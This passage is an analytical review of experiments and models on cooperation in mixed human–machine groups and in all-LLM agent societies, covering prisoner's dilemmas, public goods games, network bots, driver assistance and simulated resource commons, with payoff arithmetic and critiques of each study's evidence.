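| Permanent retaliation | 40% | 56% | 12% | 28% |
| Two other conditional rules | 5% | 20% | 42% | 12% |

Participants who always defected could expect 105 points in an average match with a partner that retaliates, compared with 150 if they had cooperated. At the experiment's exchange rate of 8 pence a point, they would lose £3.60 if that match was the one that counted for payment. Some participants may have learned that cooperating earned more, since mutual cooperation without chat rose from 34 per cent in the first three matches to 52 per cent in the last three. People in the 2019 experiment showed no such increase.

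Anwar and Georgalos conclude that people who can chat every round reciprocate with a person but cooperate unconditionally with an AI. The evidence for this is weak, as they partly acknowledge. All the rules except constant defection prescribe cooperation until somebody defects, so the others can differ only in rounds after a defection. When people played the AI and could chat before every round, just 16 per cent of rounds came after a defection. Many of the participants who never retaliated against the AI may therefore have had no occasion to. The rise in unconditional cooperation is also not statistically clear (p = 0.062), although the drop in tit-for-tat is (p = 0.001).

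GPT-5.2 played mostly like tit-for-tat. The estimated share of this strategy was 90 per cent without chat, 47 per cent with chat before the match and 64 per cent with chat before every round. Permanent retaliation was common only with chat before the match, where its share was 43 per cent. When cooperation broke down, the person had defected first in 82 to nearly 100 per cent of cases, depending on the treatment.

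Without chat, the AI almost always punished a defection, for an average of 2.4 rounds. People punished in 32 to 72 per cent of cases, for an average of 0.5 to 1.5 rounds. These figures aren't quite a fair comparison of how harsh the AI and people were. Tit-for-tat keeps defecting for as long as its partner does, so a participant who always defected would have drawn a long punishment even from a player willing to forgive at once. The AI also rarely defected first, so the figures for people probably rest on few cases.

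Chat before every round shortened punishments to an average of 0.85 rounds. In this treatment, players who had threatened to punish a defection did so only half the time when their partner defected. By Anwar and Georgalos's counts, GPT-5.2 made about 97 per cent of the threats in this treatment, so the finding mainly shows that the AI threatened more punishment than it carried out. Anwar and Georgalos instead describe it as a habit of the participants, who they say keep promises and bluff with threats. People rarely threatened the AI, and in the recorded conversations they never threatened each other.

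Earlier language models behaved less flexibly. In a 2025 study of repeated games, Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended not to forgive even a single defection. Its behaviour also did not change with the probability that the game would continue, which strongly affects how much people cooperate. Kasberger and colleagues had similarly found in 2023 that two copies of GPT-3.5 playing each other cooperated at high rates whatever the probability of continuing or the reward for cooperation. A partner that ignores the probability of continuing may keep cooperating in a game so short that a person has every reason to defect, though this can look like success when both players are AI.

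### Does the machine penalty still hold?

The machine penalty is people's lower cooperation with partners they know are machines. Anwar and Georgalos found no sign of it when people could talk to GPT-5.2, but they had no human pairs without chat, so they can't show that conversation removed it. In the closest comparison, Dvorak and Fehrler's human pairs cooperated 26 per cent of the time without chat, compared with 49 per cent for Anwar and Georgalos's participants facing the AI. However, Dvorak and Fehrler's players saw each other's moves correctly only 90 per cent of the time, which raised the belief threshold to 0.40.

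Another weakness is that participants who chatted with the AI were in Lancaster, while those who played without chat or with a human partner were in Birmingham. The student populations are similar, and location is unlikely to explain an effect as large as that of conversation, but it could explain a difference of a few points between human and AI partners.

*LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with 1,152 Chinese students, which included human pairs. The AI partners used GPT-4 with one of three personas. Cooperative agents tried to help the other player, selfish agents maximised their own score, and fair agents balanced both interests with a slight preference for their own. Participants played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and exchanged two messages with that partner before choosing.

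When participants knew that their partners were machines, they cooperated with fair agents about as much as people did with each other (p = 0.3). They cooperated significantly less with selfish agents and with cooperative agents, even though the cooperative agents kept every promise and the fair agents occasionally broke theirs. Wang and colleagues suggest that people respond well to a partner who is willing to cooperate but will not put up with being exploited. The broken promises themselves may not have increased cooperation, since the personas also differed in what they wrote and how they reasoned.

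The threat of retaliation can explain why people treated the cooperative agents differently from GPT-5.2, which also opened with cooperation almost every time. GPT-5.2 met the same person again in the next round and could retaliate. Wang and colleagues' participants never met the same partner twice, so they lost nothing by defecting against an agent that always cooperated. People could also exploit a machine safely in the single-round games.

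Retaliation cannot explain the 2019 result, because that bot also played repeatedly with the same person and adjusted to defections. Conversation with a language model may explain the difference, or people may have become more used to dealing with machines. Participants' beliefs about their partner's intentions could also matter. GPT-5.2 stated a rule for its behaviour in 98 per cent of its pre-match conversations, which gave people a direct reason to raise their estimate of p.

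People can also penalise the use of a machine when it acts for another person. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which AI made decisions on people's behalf. Those people's partners showed less trust, fairness and cooperation when they knew AI was deciding, but behaved normally when they were unsure. So people cannot be penalising machines only because nobody gets hurt when a machine loses.

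In some settings, the label may matter less than the machine's behaviour. Wang and colleagues repeated their experiment with participants who knew only that their partners could be humans or machines. The main results did not change, and participants still cooperated less with cooperative agents than with people. The 2019 researchers had told participants that a bot was human or that a human was a bot, but neither Wang and colleagues nor Anwar and Georgalos did the same with language models.

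## Groups and networks of people with machines among them

In a two-player game, a person knows who defected and can retaliate against that player alone. In a larger group, anyone who stops cooperating because of one free-rider also hurts the members who were cooperating. A single machine's behavior is also a smaller share of what each person sees, so its example has less influence. Some experiments have therefore tried other ways for machines to help, such as making occasional random moves or changing who interacts with whom.

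### The public goods game

The standard model of cooperation in groups is the public goods game. Each player receives tokens and decides how many to put into a shared account. The experimenter multiplies the total and divides it equally among all players, including those who gave nothing. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) used a version with four players, 100 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.5.

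Each contributed token becomes 1.5 tokens, which are split equally among the four players, so each player gets 0.375. The contributor loses 0.625 tokens, while the group gains 0.5. If everyone contributes all 100 of their tokens, each player ends the round with 150. If one player keeps her 100 while the others contribute everything, she ends with 212.5 and they each end with 112.5.

As in the prisoner's dilemma, a designer who builds all the players can remove this conflict by rewarding each program with the group's total earnings. People usually start by giving a good part of their endowment and then give less. *Cooperative Behavior Cascades in Human Social Networks* (2009) analyses an experiment in which contributions tended to fall over six rounds. No two participants met more than once, so they can't have been retaliating against each other. In another version, players could pay to punish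 members of their group, with each unit spent costing the target three, and contributions tended to rise.

A common explanation for the decline is that many people are conditional cooperators who don't quite match what others give. If everyone gives slightly less than the average of the previous round, the average keeps falling even though nobody set out to free-ride.

### A model with one machine

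Suppose each human gives 90 per cent of the other three players' average contribution in the previous round. If all four players are human, the group's total falls by 10 per cent a round, whatever the starting amounts. If each player gives 50 tokens in the first round, each gives 45 in the second and about 19 in the tenth, and contributions approach zero over further rounds.

Now replace one human with a machine that always gives its full endowment. If the three humans each give a share x of theirs, the next round's share is

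> 0.9 × (2x + 1)/3 = 0.6x + 0.3.

The humans' giving stops changing when x = 0.6x + 0.3, so x = 0.75. They approach that level from any starting point, because their distance from it shrinks by 40 per cent each round. Each human then ends a round with about 147 tokens and the machine with about 122. If nobody gave, each player would end with 100, so even the machine's owner is better off.

A machine that copies the humans' average from the previous round slows the decline from 10 per cent a round to about 7.5 per cent, but doesn't stop it, because the machine has no level of its own to pull the others towards. The table gives the model's predictions for humans who start at 50 tokens.

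| Fourth player | Human contribution in round 10 | Contribution in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Another human | 19 | 0 |
| Machine that gives everything | 75 | 75 |
| Machine that copies the average | 24 | 0 |
| Machine that gives nothing | less than 1 | 0 |

The prediction for the generous machine depends heavily on how closely people match others. If they give a fraction a of the average instead of 0.9, their share settles at a/(3 − 2a). At a = 0.5, this is only 0.25.

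### Testing the model with people

Mutzner and colleagues tested these three kinds of machine with 236 people recruited online. Each group had three people and one scripted player, which gave everything, matched the group's previous average, or gave nothing. The researchers told some groups that this player was an AI and others that it was human, but did not reveal its strategy.

The model predicted the experiment's results poorly. It predicts that after ten rounds, people give about 75 tokens with the generous machine and almost nothing with the free-riding one. In the experiment, average contributions started at roughly 40 to 50 tokens in every condition and fell to around 30 to 40. Groups with the generous machine tended to give slightly more. The paper is inconsistent about whether groups with the free-riding machine came second or last, but the differences were small and not statistically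 significant.

The researchers' regression suggests why. A participant gave only 0.14 tokens more for each extra token the others had given in the previous round, and 0.28 more for each extra token she herself had given in that round. About 25 tokens of her contribution depended on neither. If the 0.14 figure refers to the average of the other three players, replacing a free-riding machine with a fully generous one would eventually raise each person's contribution by only about 7 tokens.

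Contributions also fell by about 0.6 tokens a round for reasons unrelated to what others had given. Incomplete matching therefore doesn't seem to be the main cause of the decline in this experiment. Some people may have learned that they earn more by keeping their tokens.

An older experiment placed scripted players in larger groups. *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments* (Suri and Watts, 2011) arranged 24 players in networks ranging from separate cliques to a random graph, and each person played with their neighbours. In some sessions, four scripted players gave everything or nothing. In most of the networks, every human had exactly one scripted neighbour. The scripted players had very similar effects in cliques and in the random graph, so a tightly knit group did not strengthen their influence.

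### The label, the follow-up game and the hidden individual

Labelling a player as AI made almost no difference in Mutzner and colleagues' experiment. Participants gave 0.4 fewer tokens when their group included a player labelled as AI, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 3.75 fewer to 2.95 more. The researchers treated differences of less than 5 tokens as negligible, a threshold they had not preregistered. Excluding the 44 people who had doubted the description of their group did not change the conclusion.

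The true uncertainty is probably larger than this interval, because the analysis treats participants as independent even though the three people in each group saw the same totals and influenced each other. There were only about 80 groups, spread over six conditions. Every group contained a scripted player, so the experiment compares two labels and cannot show how mixed groups differ from groups of only people.

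After the ten rounds, participants played a single prisoner's dilemma with a partner the researchers described as another member of their group, but who was actually a program that always cooperated. About half of the participants whose scripted player had been labelled human cooperated, whatever strategy that player had followed. About two thirds cooperated if the player had been labelled AI and had matched the average, but neither label nor strategy made a systematic difference. People who had given more in the group game were more likely to cooperate. This suggests that habits formed in the group carried over, but it is weaker evidence of how people treat a partner they know is a machine.

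Group-level feedback may have hidden a reaction to the AI player. Participants saw the total contribution and their own payoff, but not what each member gave. Suppose one participant gave 40 tokens and the total was 160. The machine might have given 100 and the two other people 10 each, or it might have given nothing and the others 60 each. She could not tell which, so she had no reason to credit or blame the machine.

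Mutzner and colleagues acknowledge that participants could not see the machine's contributions, and expect that people might react differently if they could. The presence of other people may also have mattered. Mutzner and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Makovi and colleagues in which participants cooperated less when they believed that all their partners were machines, and only rewards and punishments together closed the gap. In two-player games, where players can see their partner's choice, disclosing that the partner is a machine has lowered cooperation in some experiments but not in others.

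### Random moves in a colour-matching task

Some groups fail even though everyone wants the same outcome. In *Locally noisy autonomous agents improve global human coordination in network experiments*, Shirado and Christakis (2017) studied this with 4,000 people in 230 networks of 20 positions each. Players could choose green, orange or purple at any time, and the group's goal was for no two neighbours to have the same colour. Players saw only their neighbours' colours. They had five minutes, and their pay depended on how quickly the whole group finished.

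The task is difficult because a group can get stuck when nobody can improve their own position. For example, four players in a line, with only two colours to choose from, might have picked green, purple, purple and green. The two in the middle clash. If the second player switches to green, she stops clashing with the third but starts clashing with the first, so she gains nothing. The same is true of the third player. But if the second player switches anyway, the first can then change to purple, which solves the line.

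In most sessions, three bots took the place of three people. A bot normally chose the colour that minimised clashes with its neighbours, but in some conditions it picked a colour at random 10 or 30 per cent of the time. Shirado and Christakis also varied whether the bots occupied the positions with the most neighbours, those with the fewest, or random ones.

Only one of the nine combinations clearly helped. When the bots held central positions and made 10 per cent of their moves at random, 17 of 20 groups solved the task, compared with 20 of 30 groups without bots. The median time fell from 232 to 103 seconds (p = 0.015). Bots that never moved at random made the people around them less flexible too, and the groups got stuck. Bots that moved at random 30 per cent of the time unsettled the whole network. At 10 per cent, the groups spent less time stuck, even in parts of the network with no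 direct link to a bot.

The researchers ran the best combination again with 340 new people and told them about the bots. These groups took about as long as the earlier ones, so knowing about the bots did not spoil the effect. The repeat also reduces the concern that the first result, the only significant one among nine comparisons, was partly luck. However, people were less satisfied with their neighbours the more randomly the bots behaved.

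The method may also be useful without people. *Random Choices can Facilitate the Solving of Collective Network Coloring Problems* (2021) applies it to groups of artificial agents. However, a designer who controls every agent and can see the whole network doesn't need random moves, since a program can solve the problem and assign each agent its colour. Shirado and Christakis tried something similar by fixing three central players at colours from a known solution. The slightly random bots did about as well, using only what they could see of their neighbours.

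### Bots that change who plays with whom

The colour task has no free-riders. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) studied a social dilemma, where people can free-ride. They had 16 people play in a network for 30 rounds. In each round, a person could pay 5 cents per neighbour to give every neighbour 10 cents, or keep the money. Players could sometimes form or break a tie after seeing what the other person had just done.

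In the main experiment, the researchers added 16 bots, each connected to one person. Neither bots that always cooperated nor bots that played tit-for-tat made much difference to the usual decline in cooperation. The model in which people give 0.9 of the previous average is wrong here too. It predicts a long-run cooperation rate of 62 per cent when a person has about 4.4 human neighbours and one bot that always cooperates, well above the 36 per cent at which groups without bots finished.

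The other bots also always cooperated, but they offered their human neighbour a chance to change a tie with somebody else. The person could refuse.

| Bots' offer | People cooperating in the first round | People cooperating in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| No bots | 65.1% | 36.4% |
| Make or break a tie at random | 67.2% | 68.1% |
| Form a tie with a cooperator | 69.9% | 31.7% |
| Break a tie with a defector | 60.4% | 79.4% |

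Introducing people to cooperators gave defectors more people to exploit. Players were more likely to cooperate when a high share of their neighbours did, and less likely when they had many neighbours. Cutting a player's tie with a defector raises that share and leaves the player with fewer neighbours. The groups in the last row happened to start with low cooperation, which exaggerates their rise, but they still finished well above the average starting rate of 68 per cent.

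The bots in this condition worked even when the researchers told people which neighbours were bots and which offers came from them. In the 2019 prisoner's dilemma experiment, by contrast, disclosure made the bot less effective. One possible reason for the difference is that people here didn't need to trust the bot's intentions, because they could see for themselves whether the neighbour it pointed to had just defected.

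In a second experiment, Shirado and Christakis placed a single bot with five ties among 16 people. The bot left neighbours who defected and looked for cooperators. If a cooperating neighbour was tied to a defector, the bot offered to break that tie. If all of that person's neighbours cooperated, it offered to introduce them to another cooperator. Cooperation was significantly higher than in groups without bots (p < 0.001), though there were only eight groups of each kind. In later rounds, more than half of the bot's actions were introductions. This approach had failed when 16 bots used it from the start, but by this stage the people being introduced were already in cooperative neighbourhoods.

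People can earn less when the cooperation rate rises if they also lose neighbours. Someone with five neighbours, 60 per cent of whom cooperate, receives 30 cents a round. If the bots cut her down to three neighbours and 80 per cent of them cooperate, she receives only 24 cents. In the experiment, the number of ties fell at first but recovered to the level of the groups without bots by the last round. *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (2024) describes such a conflict between cooperation and earnings.

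### A planner trained on simulated people

The researchers wrote the 2020 bots' rules by hand. In *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023) trained a program to learn its own rules. This "social planner" does not play the game. It sees the whole network and everyone's latest choice, then recommends which ties to form or break. People can accept or reject its recommendations. The game had the same costs and benefits, with 16 people per group and 15 rounds.

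Practising with real groups would have taken far too long, so McKee and colleagues built a human model. From the second round on, a simulated person cooperates with probability

> 1/(1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁s + β₂n + β₃r + θ)).

Here s is the number of neighbours, n is how many of them cooperate, and r is the share who cooperate. The number θ varies between simulated people, making some more cooperative than others. The researchers fitted the parameters to people's behaviour in groups without the trained planner, and also modelled how often people accept each kind of recommendation. They trained the planner for up to 50 million simulated rounds.

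Real groups started with an average cooperation rate of 69.5 per cent. They finished at these rates:

| Recommendations | Groups | People cooperating in the last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 42.8% |
| Random | 13 | 57.0% |
| Rule that separates cooperators from defectors | 11 | 61.2% |
| Trained planner | 13 | 77.7% |

The trained planner almost always recommended forming ties between cooperators and breaking ties between defectors. Early in the game, it also connected many defectors with cooperators, and later it cut more of these ties. Defectors ended up on the edge of the network with a few neighbours, nearly all of whom cooperated.

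McKee and colleagues wrote a simple set of rules that imitated this pattern. Under these rules, the planner recommended cutting a tie between a cooperator and a defector with a probability of 4.8 per cent in the first round and 72.2 per cent in the last. In 14 new groups, the rules worked about as well as the neural network, so the planner's success did not depend on anything hidden in the network. Two other planners produced equally dense or denser networks without considering people's choices, and cooperation fell under both.

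The separation rule did much worse here than the similar 2020 bots, which had raised cooperation to 79.4 per cent. The 2020 groups played twice as many rounds and included bots that always cooperated, so the two results don't directly contradict each other. But together they make it hard to say whether shunning or encouraging defectors generally works better.

Defectors earned more than cooperators throughout the game with the trained planner, yet more people came to cooperate, so money alone can't explain the change. McKee and colleagues suggest that a sense of fairness or a wish to conform may have played a part. The model of human behaviour included neither motive, but it could still reproduce the spread of cooperation because it only needed to predict how people react to their neighbours. It would be less useful if people began to distrust the planner or tried to manipulate it, because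 it doesn't account for either response.

### Driver assistance and turn-taking

Machines can also affect cooperation by helping individuals. In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had pairs of people remotely steer robotic vehicles in a version of the game of chicken. Each driver does best by going straight while the other gives way, but both lose if neither gives way. When the same two drivers meet repeatedly, they can share the benefit by taking turns going straight.

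The published data set *Chicken game with safety assistance* covers 150 pairs of drivers, 15 in each of ten conditions. In eight of the conditions, drivers had automatic braking, automatic steering, both or neither, and half of these pairs could also send messages. In the other two, the researchers switched automatic steering on or off partway through.

Sony CSL, a laboratory involved in the study, reports that automatic braking made people more willing to give way. Automatic steering had the opposite effect. Drivers pursued their own interest and did not develop a pattern of mutual concessions. In other conditions, messages helped people reach mutual concessions, but drivers with automatic steering hardly sent any.

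Shirado and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on whether the assistance supports people's decisions or replaces them. Automatic braking prevents a crash but leaves the drivers to settle who goes first. When the car steers around the other car automatically, the drivers no longer need to reach an understanding with each other. The help is useful to each driver, but the pair loses chances to learn to take turns.

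The effect was still visible within the session after the assistance ended, but Sony CSL's summary does not give its size. The evidence seems to come mainly from the 15 pairs who lost automatic steering partway through, and it does not show whether the effect would last for days or carry over to other drivers.

A follow-up study by Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues (2025), *Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism*, supports the earlier result. A more realistic setting led people to communicate more and return favours, while automatic steering drew their attention to their own interests. When the researchers combined the two, the steering had the stronger effect.

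### What people copy over the long run

These experiments cover short sessions. Evolutionary models explore what might happen over much longer periods, as people adopt behaviour they see in others. In a typical model, a person occasionally compares herself with a randomly chosen member of a large population, and is more likely to copy that member's behaviour if the member earns more than she does. The machines in the population never change their policy, but people can copy them.

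The effect of such machines is easy to calculate for the public goods game with 100 tokens if everyone gives all or nothing. A free-rider always earns 62.5 tokens more than a contributor with the same partners. Suppose a person has probability 1 − q of copying someone who earns more and probability q of copying someone who earns less, where q is below 0.5. Let m be the machines' share of the population and x the share of people who contribute. All the machines contribute.

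People stop contributing when they copy a human free-rider, which happens at a rate of

> x × (1 − m)(1 − x) × (1 − q).

They start contributing when they copy a contributor, who may be a person or a machine, at a rate of

> (1 − x) × (m + (1 − m)x) × q.

The two rates balance when

> x = mq / ((1 − m)(1 − 2q)).

If a fifth of the population are machines, half of the people end up contributing when q is 0.4, but only about 3 per cent do when q is 0.1. The machines are therefore very effective among people who often copy less successful players, and nearly useless among people whose copying closely follows earnings. When q is 0.4, raising the machines' share to a third makes everyone contribute.

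The result also depends on people copying machines as readily as they copy each other. If they copy only other people, the machines no longer count toward the second rate, and free-riding spreads until no person contributes. Making the machines more generous would then only increase what free-riders gain.

The experiments give reason to doubt that people learn this way. Mutzner and colleagues' participants could not see what any individual gave or earned, so they had no particular person to copy. In McKee and colleagues' groups, cooperation spread even though defectors earned more. A model of imitation may still describe slower changes in what people consider normal, but q would have to be measured, and it may well differ between human and machine examples.

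*Promoting Cooperation in the Public Goods Game using Artificial Intelligent Agents* (Hintze and Adami, 2024) studies how artificial agents could raise contributions in this game. A machine that copies people is more promising if it copies one person instead of the average. In the game with 100 tokens, a contributor normally gets back 0.375 tokens for each token she gives. If two of the other players are machines that match her contribution, each token she gives brings in two more, and she gets back 1.125 tokens. Giving is then profitable for her because she partly decides what the machines do, but the machines' owners bear the cost.

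Other models assume that people react to what the group still needs. In a collective-risk dilemma, a minimum number of members must contribute, or everyone may lose what they kept. *The art of compensation* (2022) models groups in which people adapt while machines follow a fixed policy. If a group of six needs four contributors and two members are machines that always contribute, its human members behave like a group of four that needs two contributors. Adding machines that never contribute changes nothing, as long as the numbers of people and required contributors stay the same.

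*The art of compensation* finds that when the risk of loss is high, replacing people with very cooperative machines can make the remaining members less cooperative. A contribution affects the outcome only if the group would otherwise fall one short of the minimum needed to avoid the loss. If the machines can reach that minimum by themselves, nobody else has a selfish reason to contribute. The group still avoids the loss, but it would be badly prepared to do so without the machines.

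A generous machine leads people to give more if they imitate it, but less if they contribute only what the group still needs. In the second case, how much they give depends on what they expect from the machine. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, an experiment with real participants, people wrongly believed that artificial agents would contribute less to the common effort. In the mixed groups that succeeded, the human members mostly made larger contributions early in the game.

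## Societies made up only of language-model agents

Some researchers study groups in which every member is a language model. They do this partly because AI systems may soon deal with each other for human clients, and partly because such groups cost much less than human volunteers. Unlike self-play agents, which also form AI-only systems, these agents have not been trained to play together. Each agent's expectations of the others come from text, most of which people wrote.

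### How a simulated society works

An agent in such a society consists of a language model and a program that calls it repeatedly. Whenever the agent has to act, the program sends the model a prompt containing the rules of the game, the agent's name, a record of recent events and the decision to make. The program reads the decision from the model's written reply, works out the results for everyone and adds them to the agents' records. In some simulations, the agents also write messages to each other before the next round.

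Usually, a single model generates every agent's behavior. In a society of twelve, each agent is a separate series of calls to that model, and the agents differ only in their names, their records and the randomness in the model's word choices.

In reinforcement learning, experience changes the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output. In these simulations the weights stay fixed, and an agent learns only in the sense that its next prompt contains different text. The new text may come from the agent's own growing record, messages from other agents, or advice the program has passed on from earlier agents. If the program deleted all this text, the agent would keep nothing it had learned.

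### A lake that can run out of fish

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five agents share a resource that can collapse. In one version, the resource is a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, the agents privately decide how much to catch, then see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. If the stock falls below 5 tons, fishing ends. A run succeeds if the stock lasts 12 months.

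If the stock is h and the group catches x, next month's stock is 2(h − x), so the stock shrinks if the group catches more than half of it. With a full lake, the agents can therefore take 50 tons a month, or 10 each. If each takes just 11, the stock falls to 90, then 70, then 30, and the fourth month's catch empties the lake.

Two other versions apply the same arithmetic to sheep on a pasture and factories on a river. Each model had 15 runs, five per version. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for the full year in eight runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in seven and GPT-4 Turbo in six. Most of the other models never succeeded, and the smaller ones usually used up the resource in the first month.

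The models were bad at calculating a sustainable catch. When they chose alone, they picked a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time. Discussion made up for some of this. Without it, the four most successful models overused the resource by about 22 per cent more.

Piatti and colleagues also added a sentence to each agent's memory warning that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. This made the resource last four months longer on average. They describe the warning as a form of moral reasoning that asks what would happen if everybody did the same. But it also gave the agents the result of the calculation they had been getting wrong, so it may have helped mainly with the arithmetic.

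In another test, four GPT-4o agents managed the resource for three months before a fifth joined with instructions to maximise its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53 to 33 per cent. In one successful run, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

### Newer models that write their own laws

These models are now out of date. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer ones in a variant of the fishing game, though most were their developers' smaller and cheaper versions. Each agent needs seven tons per round to survive and is permanently eliminated if its catch and savings fall short. In half of the runs, the agents could also propose laws, written as short computer programs, and vote on them. This table gives the number of successful runs out of five.

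| Model | Lake lasted, no laws | Lake lasted and nobody starved, no laws | Lake lasted and nobody starved, with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Without laws, the lake lasted in 29 of 40 runs, a higher share than GPT-4o achieved in 2024. However, GPT-4o's figure also covers the pasture and the river, where models did worse than at the lake, and its agents could not starve. The newer models still differ widely. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents exhausted the lake in every run without laws. Mistral Large 3 agents never overfished as a group, but in every run some of them caught too little to live on.

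Laws raised the number of runs without starvation from 21 to 30. The improvement is statistically significant by itself (p = 0.035) but not after correcting for Rehm's six comparisons (p = 0.21).

In the harshest version, the lake shrinks until it can feed only four of the five agents. Even with laws, only one run in 40 avoided starvation. The agents often proposed removing members, but passed only two of the 118 such proposals whose preview named the member to be removed. Rehm then put different forms of a single removal law to a vote. It passed 8 per cent of the time if the preview named the agent to be removed, and 55 per cent if the removal would happen only later. Most voters in the second case described the removal in their own words, so they hadn't overlooked it.

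Small changes to the prompt had even larger effects. When food was scarcest, agents accepted their own removal 91 per cent of the time after reading a sentence about duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent of the time after one about self-interest. Because the rate depended so heavily on the wording, it is hard to say how readily the models accept sacrifice in general.

When the models could reason at length before answering, the number of runs without starvation rose from one to eleven. All eleven groups avoided starvation by removing members, but Rehm's measure still counts these runs as successes because nobody starved. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), a study of shared energy use, cites evidence from other games that stronger reasoning does not reliably produce cooperation. It also notes that capable models can fail to coordinate even when doing so requires no sacrifice.

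### Strategies passed between generations

In GovSim, agents can persuade a greedy member to take less. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) used a game in which agents can judge each other only by their records. Twelve agents start with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds, the program pairs them up, and one agent in each pair may give some of its units to the other, who receives double that amount. The roles alternate. No two agents meet again, so nobody can repay a gift or a refusal directly, and an agent gains from giving only if later donors reward it.

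The program shows the donor what the recipient gave in its last turn as donor, what the recipient's partner in that turn had given before that, and so on for up to three steps. The donor can then see whether someone who gave little was being mean or was responding to a partner who had been mean to others.

After the last round, the six richest agents stay and the other six leave. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write strategies of their own. This continues for ten generations.

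If nobody gives, everyone finishes with 10 units. If everyone always gives everything, half the agents have 30 units after the first round and the rest have none, for an average of 15. Total wealth then doubles in each of the remaining 11 rounds, so the final average is 15 × 2¹¹, or 30,720 units.

Of the three models Vallinder and Hughes tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet became much more cooperative in three of its five runs. Cooperation among Gemini 1.5 Flash agents increased somewhat but often collapsed again, and GPT-4o became less generous in all five runs. In sample strategies, Claude's opening gift rose from 40 per cent of its units in the first generation to 62 per cent in the tenth, while GPT-4o's fell from 20 to 6 per cent.

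Small differences at the start may have mattered. The average gift in the first generation was between 50 and 54 per cent in the three successful Claude runs, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect a threshold, but five runs are too few to establish one.

When the richest agents are chosen to survive, stingy strategies will spread unless other agents penalise them, because an agent that gives less to the same partners keeps more. More generous agents were more likely to survive in six generations of Claude's best run, compared with two for GPT-4o. New Claude agents also tended to be more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents tended to be less generous. Some of the apparent cultural learning may therefore be the model's own tendency towards or away from generosity, which every new agent reintroduces.

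Vallinder and Hughes also let donors spend units to destroy a recipient's units, two for each one spent. Gemini agents did this in 14 per cent of encounters and ended up with far fewer units. Claude agents did it in fewer than one encounter in a thousand, yet ended up with more units than when they lacked the option. The threat alone might explain this gain, but Claude's results varied so much between runs that it could be due to chance.

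No one seems to have published a rerun of Vallinder and Hughes' experiment with current models. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies a similar game in which agents can gossip publicly about each other. Vallinder and Hughes' agents also only met copies of themselves, so a Claude agent that opens with 62 per cent might do badly among GPT-4o agents that open with 6 per cent.

### Names that nobody chose

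Sometimes agents have no conflict of interest and only need to settle on the same option, as in the lever game. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in a journal in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested whether a group can do this without central direction. They repeatedly paired 24 agents at random. Both agents in a pair picked a letter from a list of ten, and each gained 100 points if they matched and lost 50 if they didn't. The prompt listed the agent's last five encounters but did not mention that the agent belonged to a group.

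All groups settled on a single letter, and with three of the four models they did so by the fifteenth round. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

The letters had no meaning in the game, but groups settled on some much more often than others. Ashery and colleagues traced this in a simpler version with only Q and M, using Llama 3.1. An agent chose M 51 per cent of the time in the first encounter, which is no more than chance, and 56 per cent by the third. The model treated the two letters differently when its memory contained failures, a bias that testing agents with no history could not have revealed. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M next 85 per cent of the time. With the letters swapped, it chose Q only 45 per cent of the time.

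Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used the other letter, and measured how many it took to convert everyone else. An earlier experiment with people had found a tipping point at about 25 per cent of the group. For the language models, the tipping point ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) to 67 per cent, depending on the model and the letter. Llama 3.1 groups switched from Q to M without any outside pressure.

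Critics objected in 2025 that a model could produce such results by reproducing what it had read about the human experiments. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested this with twelve small, publicly downloadable models. Several groups appeared to agree from the first encounter, always on the first name in the list. When each agent received the names in its own random order, most groups took longer but still agreed on the same name. This suggested that they needed some negotiation, though much less than a standard mathematical model of the game predicts. Ashery and colleagues had shuffled their lists from the start.

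The prisoner's dilemma gave clearer evidence of memorised behaviour. In a version where cooperating always had the higher payoff, the model Qwen3-32B cooperated for nine rounds and then defected in the final round 32 per cent of the time. People often defect at the end of the normal game because nobody can retaliate any more, but in this version the model had nothing to gain by defecting.

### What copies of one model share

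When Ashery and colleagues offered the whole alphabet, groups consistently settled on A, because most agents chose it before they had any experience. Suppose each copy of a model picks A with probability 0.8 and otherwise chooses evenly among nine other letters. Two copies then match on the first try with probability

> 0.8² + 9 × (0.2/9)² ≈ 0.64.

If a person picks evenly among ten letters, the model matches them only 10 per cent of the time. If the person also favours A, picking it with probability 0.3, they match 26 per cent of the time. As with self-play agents, testing the model only with copies of itself would greatly overstate how well it coordinates with people.

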